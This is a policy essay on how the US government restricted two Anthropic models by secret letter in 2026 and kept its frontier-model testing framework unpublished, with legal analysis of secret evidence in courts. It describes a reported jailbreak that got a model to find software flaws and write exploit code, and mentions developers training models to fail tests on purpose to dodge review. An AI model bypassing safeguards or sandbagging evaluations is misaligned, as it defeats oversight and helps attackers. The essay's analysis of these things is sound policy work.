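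In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. It required licences for advanced chips in most of the world and capped sales to many countries. It also introduced the first controls on the *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most capable closed models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Its published reason, quoted by Egan, was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

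Commerce gave more weight to the rule's drawbacks, which a new government is entitled to do, but it did not say that the threat had shrunk. Because the rule was public, anyone could see what Commerce was giving up.

The reversals on Nvidia's chips for China were harder to follow. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to fall below the 2023 thresholds. In April 2025 the government privately told the company that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July it announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. He also linked the decision to trade negotiations over rare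 earths. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales, and in December President Trump announced that it could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share.

Officials published no finding that the supercomputer risk had gone away. They argued instead that Chinese firms would otherwise buy from Huawei. Outsiders could at least challenge that claim, because Kessler had told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. But a revenue share doesn't affect where a chip ends up, and it left outsiders wondering how serious the original danger had been.

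In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls by letting BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items the rules already cover. Mayer Brown described the bill as still pending at the end of June. By then officials had restricted remote use of an AI model by writing to its maker.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", until further notice, and threatening criminal and civil penalties (Bloomberg's *Lutnick's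 letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The department did not publish the letter. An unnamed official told Axios in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that another company had claimed it could *jailbreak* Mythos, or get it to do things its safeguards are supposed to prevent. Anthropic, however, understood the problem to be with Fable. The other company was Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. According to POLITICO's reconstruction, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House on 11 June, reportedly after the administration had asked for feedback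 on the model.

### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It had also read a report that it believed was the basis of the order, though officials had apparently not confirmed this. It wrote that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It had spent weeks before the release testing the safeguards with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups, and nobody had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks,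 so applying this standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry.

People close to the company told POLITICO that the White House gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, without detailing the threat or making any real offer to work together. They also said that officials had raised no objection to Fable in several conversations before its release.

Anthropic published more details on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Amazon researchers' prompts had led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the demonstration code, including Anthropic's small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5.

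### The administration's account

A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). By this account, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities, so the concern was much larger than a few minor bugs.

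Officials also told POLITICO that they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". About six senior people, including Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, then spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in three calls. They asked him to withdraw the model voluntarily while the company fixed the weakness. He asked for more time and information and made no commitment. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" and said the administration had spent hours pleading with the company to cooperate. Officials had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb, and they could not understand why he would leave a model running with a known weakness in its safeguards.

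David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, defended the order under his own name. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he described the bypass as enabling "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He denied that the order had anything to do with the company's earlier disputes with the government, including the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

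### Where the accounts conflict

Both sides agree that Amazon found a bypass, that officials asked for the model to be taken down, and that Amodei did not agree to do so. They disagree about how dangerous the bypass was and how much officials told him about it. They also disputed whether he was at a wellness retreat when officials first called, and the company flatly denied that he was.

Nearly all the administration's claims come from unnamed officials, and the company's claims about the calls mostly come from unnamed people too. Anthropic has offered the better evidence on severity so far, because it named the models it tested and said what they could do. Anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison, but the public doesn't have it, and Anthropic was testing its own product during a dispute that threatened its business. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export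 controls on Anthropic* describes an open letter in which nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company's general point, writing that the models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Their knowledge of other models is relevant, but we can't infer from it what the National Security Agency saw.

The claim about the full cyber abilities could also be true. If six companies did unlock them, Anthropic's comparison covered only the mildest part of the problem. To support the claim without revealing the bypass method, officials could have named a task that Fable performed after the bypass and that no other public model could perform.

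Kessler later told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised the alarm. Members learned that CAISI had apparently done an assessment, but not what it found or whether it was finished before Lutnick signed the letter.

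### The letter's legal basis

For three days lawyers had to guess which law Lutnick had used. On 15 June Egan thought the 2018 Act was most likely, and described its power to require licences for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, also expected an is-informed letter under the export regulations. Later that day Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that it had seen a copy of the letter. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

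Lutnick named a kind of danger, as the regulation required, but did not say who posed it or what they might do with the models. The press reports seem to contradict each other, but both fit the text. Bloomberg wrote that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters wrote that he acted because officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern might obtain the models.

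He relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS impose a licence requirement by notifying a company when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other, section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, is the shortcut for emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before.

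The first provision fits a worldwide ban poorly. The regulation concerns intelligence services in specific countries, including Russia and China, but the ban also covered people like a Canadian accountant using Fable for spreadsheets. Mayer Brown, a law firm, grants that the models' reported abilities gave officials some public basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm found no precedent for using the regulation against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

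A more basic objection is that using a model remotely may not be an export. The user types a question and receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to restrict remote access.

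Commerce could answer in at least two ways. It could argue that access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology, because foreign laboratories can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train their own on the answers, a practice called *distillation*. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that BIS does not consider it an export to give a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code, even though skilled people can reverse engineer it. Rozenshtein suggests a second argument, that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack tool, might qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop or use controlled items. That would be a sensible basis for controlling those answers, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves, without naming any controlled items or category of answers.

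The critics' reading of the law on remote access seems better to me, though the statute is broad and courts tend to defer to the government on national security. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026).

None of these objections depends on a secret fact. But lawyers could not test the ban against the text of the regulation until journalists had the letter, because the government had previously cited only "national security authorities".

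### Why the government lifted the controls

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again to say that "appropriate safeguards" allowed certain trusted partners, listed in an annex, to use Mythos 5 (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Fable remained unavailable. Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards, but he did not explain the phrase, as Axios noted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

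On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. This time he announced the decision himself, in a post that cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. In his letter, which Reuters saw and DW summarised, he tied the decision to promises from Anthropic, including a promise to detect and address security risks proactively. Fox Business, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, wrote that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

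Unlike with the Nvidia chips, there was new evidence this time, but it came from the company, Anthropic. It reported that it had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The new classifier would also interrupt more harmless coding work. Anthropic added that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

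If this accurately reports CAISI's view, it weakens the government's case. Kessler had said that the department's risk assessments were done at CAISI, and its researchers apparently thought highly even of the safeguards that officials had treated as inadequate. They may have meant only that the safeguards were strong compared with other companies', in which case there could still be a serious gap. The public can't tell, because it has only a second-hand account of their view. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that, a few days after a presidential order on AI testing in early June, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of models.

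The classifier also explains the reversal only for Fable, the model it was added to. Mythos has fewer safeguards by design. Officials may have been satisfied because Anthropic still limited Mythos to approved organisations and was coordinating with the government on expanding the list. If so, Mythos was still controlled in practice, but by agreement rather than by a licence requirement that anyone could challenge.

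### Criticism of the order

Egan did not object to private letters in general, but he called the breadth of this one unprecedented. He also thought it unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic, which was leading some people to suspect a vendetta. He suggested that Commerce publish guidance on the nature of the threat, how to remove it, and how likely other models were to have the same weakness. But he doubted that Commerce would have much alternative to one-off private orders as long as the government resisted broader safety rules for AI.

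Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI in the same administration, called the move "baffling". He pointed out that the government had loosened controls on advanced chips for China while cutting off close allies from a model they used to find weaknesses in their own systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, he complained that there was no text to analyse and "no actual policy to criticize", only two hostile parties telling different stories. He wrote this before the letter became public, so part of the complaint no longer applies.

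Ball compares regulating AI with regulating medicines. A statute limits the grounds on which the Food and Drug Administration can reject a drug, officials must explain the problem in writing, and the company can appeal inside the agency and then in court. He wants Congress to write comparable rules for AI, though not necessarily with a single agency in charge. He thinks politicians should decide how much risk the country accepts, but that assessing the severity of a particular jailbreak requires technical judgement. Here, a few very busy officials made that judgement in a day about a company they already disliked. He also blames Anthropic, which he thinks was naive to release the model without explicit approval, whatever the written policy said.

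Other critics focused on consistency. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* noted that the same technique reportedly worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which officials did not restrict. On 18 June two Republicans and two Democrats in the House asked Lutnick for the factual basis of his finding and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard and what would persuade him to lift the order (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They offered to hear some of the answers in a classified session. Their questions show that even members of Congress had been told little in the first week.

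Foreign users were in an even weaker position. Public debate over the 2018 Act gave American voters some say in these powers, but it gave none to foreigners, the people Lutnick's letter named. The British MP Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off.

### The case for acting fast and in private

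Officials believed that a widely available model could be turned into a skilled attacker's tool. If they were right, any user might discover how during the months a public consultation takes. Announcing the consultation would also reveal that a bypass existed and give attackers a reason to act quickly before the ban. A private letter takes effect immediately and does not describe the method to anyone who doesn't already know it.

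A letter is also easy to undo. The controls lasted 18 days, and the government relaxed them as soon as it was satisfied about some users. Even if officials were wrong, customers lost the product only for that time, and many could use Anthropic's other models. The controls may have prevented attacks on hospitals or banks if officials were right. Writing to one company also avoids imposing a rule on a whole industry before anyone knows enough to draft it. The chip controls of 2022 began the same way, and a reasoned public rule followed within weeks. Kessler described the Anthropic order to Congress as a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

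This is a good argument for acting quickly and hiding the technique. It does little to justify withholding details from Anthropic, which already had the model, could keep a secret and was the only party able to repair the safeguards. If the company is right that it received only a verbal description, officials delayed the fix they were asking for. The argument also depends on the danger being particular to Fable, because an emergency order against one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help from a competitor's.

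Kessler told the House committee that the letter was also valuable because companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the ..." if they avoid the voluntary testing route in Executive Order 14409, issued in early June. This may well make companies more cooperative. But a company can be deterred from a specific act only if it knows what the act is, and Anthropic had let the government test Fable before release. Other developers are likely to conclude that they should keep officials happy, which would not necessarily make their models safer.

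### Which layers became public?

| Layer | 12 June | 30 June | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measure | Public, mainly through Anthropic's statement; no end date | Public, including the wording of the order; Lutnick announced the withdrawal | Public |
| Legal authority | "National security authorities" and export controls, with no statute named | Both provisions known, because journalists obtained the letter | Kessler discussed is-informed letters openly in Congress |
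| The standard | Unknown | "Unacceptable risk" of military intelligence use, with no level of capability attached | Kessler expected public, industry-wide rules |
| The finding | An unnamed official's remark about a jailbreak | A risk of diversion in June's first letter, and an acceptable risk in the last | "Our evaluation of the risks" |
| The evidence | Anthropic's description of a demonstration | Anthropic's summary of the Amazon report and its own comparison tests | Kessler attributed risk assessments to CAISI without giving results |

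Officials disclosed very little of this. Anthropic revealed the measure and described the evidence, and journalists revealed the legal authority. That fits Sagar's view that the public learns more from unauthorised disclosures than from formal oversight, although this disclosure was unusually harmless because the letter contained no technical secrets. It also depended partly on luck, because Anthropic is famous, had hundreds of millions of users and was willing to criticise the government in public. A small company that received the same letter about an obscure product might have complied quietly, without anyone outside knowing.

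Other developers need to know the standard more than any other layer, but it is the layer they have learned least about. An engineer cannot tell from "unacceptable risk" whether a model crosses the line if it finds minor bugs after a bypass, or only if it writes working attacks that no rival can match. In 2022, BIS defined the line for chips with numbers that manufacturers could measure. Numbers are harder to choose for jailbreaks, but Anthropic and several other companies have begun drafting a severity scale based on how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Officials could adopt a similar scale and publish the level at which they would step in, while keeping every actual jailbreak secret.

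## Can the public judge an AI testing regime whose rules are secret?

Ten days before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a gentler way of dealing with dangerous models, under which developers would volunteer them for government testing before release. Officials finished the testing rules by August and showed them to some of the companies, but have refused to publish them. This secrecy reaches further than in the Anthropic case, where officials withheld their evidence about two models, because the rules will apply to every later model.

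### What Executive Order 14409 says

The third section of the White House order directs several agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*, the category that the order singles out. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define the category any further.

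The agencies' second job is to design a "voluntary framework" with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, partly so that these partners can protect critical infrastructure. The order places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, although press reports often describe them as a period before public release. It sets no limit on how long the partners may then have the model before everyone else.

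According to Breaking Defense (2026), most of the system is voluntary, but companies cannot opt out of the NSA's part. The agency presumably needs a company's help to test an unreleased model, but can test it like any other customer once it is on sale.

The order also says that nothing in this section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This does not stop officials from using powers they have under other laws, and Lutnick used export controls less than two weeks later. The order's last section says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue officials merely for ignoring the clause. An essay in Just Security argues that the President could not lawfully have created a licensing system by order anyway, because he would have needed a statute.

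### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, staff from invited companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to Washington to review the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to give the details only to participating companies. Allied governments did not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners.

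The order classifies the tests but not the framework, though it does not require officials to publish the framework. The official who spoke to Axios implied that the framework was unclassified, saying that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

Twenty-eight organisations asked the President on 9 September to release the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions for security or confidentiality, but wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not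 know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The lawsuit and the 30 withheld records

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and lets agencies refuse only on listed grounds. It sued four agencies on 1 September to enforce the request, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argued that the President had meant to classify only the benchmarking method, and that the framework appeared to be unclassified because officials had shown it to private companies. The group wanted a quick answer because new models were already under review, and a ruling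 a year later would come too late for anyone to question how officials had treated them.

The White House science office soon released 132 pages with nearly all the text blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that two senior officials had been involved. The two sides then reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the trusted partners and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

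On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied on behalf of all four agencies. Despite the agreement, it declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. It sent a *Vaughn index*, a list in which an agency describes each record it is withholding and gives a legal ground. Protect Democracy posted the letter and index online. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) breaks down the 30 records, which come to 60 pages:

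| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, cited as the record of the scheme's legal authority | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. Officials wrote in their letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That wording does not match the standard for either Secret or Top Secret, so readers cannot tell which level officials meant. The claim also conflicts with what the White House official implied in August. The official may have been speaking loosely, or someone may have classified the framework afterwards. Classification rules allow this even after a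 member of the public has requested a document, but only if a senior official takes charge of the decision. If the framework was classified later, the date would help a judge decide whether officials were protecting a secret or resisting the request.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Officials cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which limits what happens to the cyber threat information that companies give the government, to encourage them to share it. The Act seems to fit material that companies supplied better than it fits rules that officials wrote.

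Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. Officials say they drew the trusted partners from customer lists that AI companies had given them in confidence.

Exemption 5 protects internal communications, including legal advice, discussions before a decision and some communications involving the President and close advisers. A draft order with lawyers' comments is a typical example. The framework differs because officials had declared it finished, and the protection for deliberation generally does not cover a policy that an agency has adopted. The presidential privilege can cover final documents, but the framework is harder to call an internal communication after it was shown to a group of companies.

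The Act also requires officials to release any part of the records that they can reasonably separate from the rest, and they said there was none. That is a strong claim about the framework, because the order had already made public its purpose, the 30-day period and several of the subjects it would cover. Officials could probably also have explained the legal authority without releasing their lawyers' advice, for example by saying briefly that the President needs no statute to ask companies for voluntary help, if that is their view.

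The messages' dates show that officials were already approving partners on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so they made at least the first choices without the finished rules. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

### Which parts need to be secret?

Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, noted that it was unclear in August whether officials were worried about national security or simply did not want outside experts to comment. The best argument for secrecy, made in The Next Web's otherwise fairly critical *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, is that adversaries could learn what the government checks. Developers might also train their models to pass the checks. How much these risks matter depends on which part of the scheme officials publish.

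Both are good arguments for hiding the test questions. A model that has seen the questions in training may score highly without having the skill, or a developer may train it to fail on purpose so that it avoids review. A realistic test might also include a working attack on real software. But when the questions are hidden, outside experts cannot point out bad ones. In an article that Protect Democracy submitted to the court, Jake Taylor, a former White House science official, argues that the government should build public, standardised testing tools, and that trust in them matters more than what adversaries might learn. His view is more convincing for tools that can generate new problems than for a fixed list of questions, which would be useless soon after publication.

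The threshold is a harder case. Axios reported that it is classified and that officials will share it only "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that developers may therefore not know in advance whether their models meet it. If officials published the qualifying score, a developer might aim just below it, as Nvidia did with its chips. But officials could keep the score secret and still say, for instance, that a model qualifies if it can break into a well-defended company network without expert help. A developer who responded by building a model that couldn't do this would be doing what the government wanted.

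Secrecy is hardest to defend for definitions. The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models. The exemption may be a mistake, because users can strip the safeguards from an open model and nobody can recall it once people have copied it. It may be sensible if open models are well behind the best closed ones, or if a review would only drive their developers abroad. People can argue about this without secret evidence, and an attacker gains nothing from hearing of the exemption, since it is obvious which models are available to download. Yet the public learned about the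 exemption only because journalists spoke to people who knew what the framework contained.

Officials have some reason to withhold the names of trusted partners. The list would help a thief who wanted early access to a powerful hacking model, and AI companies do not want rivals to see their customers. Neither reason applies to the criteria for choosing partners, or to a count of how many are banks, hospitals or software firms. Withholding the names of the developers taking part may also protect little, because OpenAI and Google have both said publicly that they gave the government early access to models.

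Publishing test results can be dangerous while a weakness remains unfixed. Criminals could learn from a detailed report on a model that helps with attacks on water systems which model to use and what to ask it. The risk is much smaller if officials publish only the model's name, the test date and whether the model crossed the threshold, or if they wait until the developer has fixed the problem. CAISI shared information about models' capabilities with the public, according to Gizmodo, until it was reportedly told to stop in June. Without published results, the public cannot tell whether a newly released model passed, failed and was repaired, or was never submitted for testing.

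Officials therefore have a good case for hiding the questions, the exact scores and some results, and a weaker one for hiding the partners' names. It is hard to believe that all seven pages of the framework consist of material like this. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly accepts secrecy for details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but not for definitions and general criteria.

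### Trust, favouritism and large companies

The Cato Institute argues that evaluations are meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. If nobody knows who the evaluators are or what they checked, people have to take the government's word as well as the company's. Sceptics may attribute an approval to political connections or a refusal to a grudge. Secrecy also hurts honest developers, who cannot show that their models passed on merit.

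But the essay goes too far when it calls such a framework worse than none. Secret testing can still find flaws, and a developer can fix them whether or not the public trusts the testers. The order is also meant to let operators of critical infrastructure prepare their defences before a model is widely available. However, secret testing cannot easily reassure people who already distrust the government.

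The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is more concerned with deliberate abuse. Officials could secretly approve the Republican National Committee for early access before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold up a model while releasing a competitor's. The left-leaning think tank presents these as hypotheticals and offers no evidence that either has happened. It also accepts that the June action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it argues that outsiders would struggle to detect such abuse, and that an administration in an open dispute with one of the main developers has not earned the benefit of the doubt. Published criteria would not prevent favouritism, but a rejected applicant could compare its own case with them.

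Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories fear that sharing the rules only with the largest companies will entrench those companies. A developer that knows the rules can plan its security, contracts and release dates around them, while its competitors have to guess. Reports differ on who was included. Forlini reported that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August meeting, whereas The Next Web, citing Semafor, wrote that officials had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Many small firms are far below the threshold and would lose little by not knowing the rules, but while the threshold is secret, they can confirm this only by asking the government about each model. Ropes & Gray expects that foreign developers could also face trouble at home for handing a model to an American intelligence agency.

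### Is the scheme really voluntary?

If developers can refuse without consequences, they need less justification from the government, because they can decide for themselves whether the rules are acceptable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), however, describes the order as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", citing the withdrawal of Fable and the restricted launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

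OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 is good evidence that companies take requests from officials seriously. On 26 June the company released the model only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The think tank quotes Axios reporting that the government approved a general release on 8 July. The model came out the next day.

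Developers have good reason to treat the framework as compulsory, because Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, has warned companies that avoid the voluntary route. A defender of the scheme could correctly reply that OpenAI agreed, that the delay lasted less than two weeks, and that companies often do what a government asks because they want its business or goodwill, but none of this accounts for the warning.

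The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite concern, that major developers might decline to take part and leave gaps in coverage. Both problems could exist at once, since a company that depends on government contracts may feel unable to refuse while one with less to lose stays out. The framework's text might show whether refusing has stated consequences, but it would not show an unwritten threat.

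If the critics are right, the framework resembles the secret law that Manes objected to, because companies must in practice follow rules that the public cannot read. Thompson's defence of secrecy would not help officials either, since it depends on an open debate about the rules for keeping secrets. The government announced in an executive order that the tests would be secret, but the legislature never voted on it, and nobody announced in advance that the framework would be secret too.

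### What the European Union and California publish

The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act both regulate the most capable models under published rules, but neither requires anyone to publish test questions.

| | United States framework | EU AI Act | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | Withheld, apart from the focus on cyber capabilities | Published definition of models with "systemic risk" | Published definition of "frontier models" |
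| Threshold | Classified | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations, with published criteria for other cases | Above 10²⁶ training operations, with extra duties for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Who is covered | Withheld | The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk | Companies can work it out from the law |
| Results | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Mostly reported to regulators in confidence | Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments |

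The number of operations used in training is a crude measure of a model's danger. A small model trained specifically for hacking could be more dangerous than a large one that writes essays, and the NSA's tests may well identify it better. Companies do much of the testing under the European and Californian laws, so the public mostly reads developers' accounts of products they sell, which could be less accurate than a competent agency's secret tests.

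Both laws also keep a good deal confidential. European regulators must protect trade secrets and public security interests in what companies send them. In California, reports of serious safety incidents go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public records requests. But when a Californian developer removes something from a document it has to publish, it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. American officials could likewise publish the framework's seven pages with each deletion labelled, so readers could see whether officials had removed an attack method, a customer's name or a rule.

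## What can courts do with evidence that one side may not see?

American export control law leaves companies few grounds to sue, but one is that officials violated the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking liberty or property without due process, which usually means telling people the case against them and letting them reply. If part of the case is secret, a judge has to decide how much of that part the company must see and who should examine the rest.

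### How courts handle a secret document

In the hypothetical suspension, officials hold an intercepted message about attacking a power grid and a transcript of prompts that got the model to produce an attack. The simplest procedure is for the judge to read both documents in private, without the company. American law allows this when, for example, a group challenges its listing as a foreign terrorist organisation. The judge can check that the documents exist and roughly match what officials claim. But the judge hears only the officials' explanation, and may not know enough to ask whether the tester had switched the safeguards off, which the company's engineers might notice immediately.

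A second option is an unclassified substitute. In criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets prosecutors replace a secret document with a summary or an admission of facts, provided the defendant can still defend himself about as well as he could with the original. If no substitute is good enough, the judge can dismiss the charge. Civil courts sometimes ask for something similar. In 2011, a federal appeals court held that the Treasury should have considered giving Al Haramain, an Oregon charity whose assets it had frozen, a summary of the secret evidence or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read it. The judges still upheld the charity's designation because they thought the result would have been the same. With a summary of the intercept, the company could reply that its model was not available in the group's country at the time, but it still could not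 show that a translator had misread the message.

The state secrets privilege removes the evidence from the case. The government can use it to refuse to produce a document, and the judge may dismiss the case if it cannot go on without that document. The company would then lose without any ruling on whether officials were right. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), began when three widows sued over the crash of a military aircraft that was testing secret equipment. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the accident report, and no judge read it. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures but not how the secret equipment worked. A court nevertheless refused to reopen the case in 2005.

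Britain uses *special advocates*, security-cleared barristers who represent the excluded person's interests in the secret part of a hearing. They cross-examine officials about the evidence and argue for more of it to be disclosed. An advocate can talk freely to the person before reading the evidence, but afterwards needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them. Having an advocate to spot a weak inference in the intercept is much better than having nobody. The transcript would be harder for an advocate to assess, because the people who best understand it work for the company and the advocate can't show it to them.

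### The gist requirement in Britain and the European Union

Special advocates can do little for someone who does not know what to tell them. In *Secretary of State v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords considered control orders, which restricted where terrorism suspects could live, whom they could meet and when they could leave home. The judges held that a suspect must be told enough about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions. This minimum is called the *gist*. Officials can withhold sources and much of the detail, but the hearing is unfair if the suspect is told only general assertions and the decisive evidence is secret, even if that evidence is very convincing.

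Under the rule, officials must choose between disclosing the gist and giving up the measure. In AF's case they gave up the order, which left the public less safe if he was dangerous. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, agreed with the result only because he felt bound by a European Court of Human Rights decision he thought was wrong.

The rule also has limits. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance brought a discrimination claim. The Supreme Court held that he was not entitled to the gist, because his liberty was not at stake and he could seek compensation. Courts might or might not apply the rule to an AI company, because a suspension doesn't confine anyone but could destroy the business.

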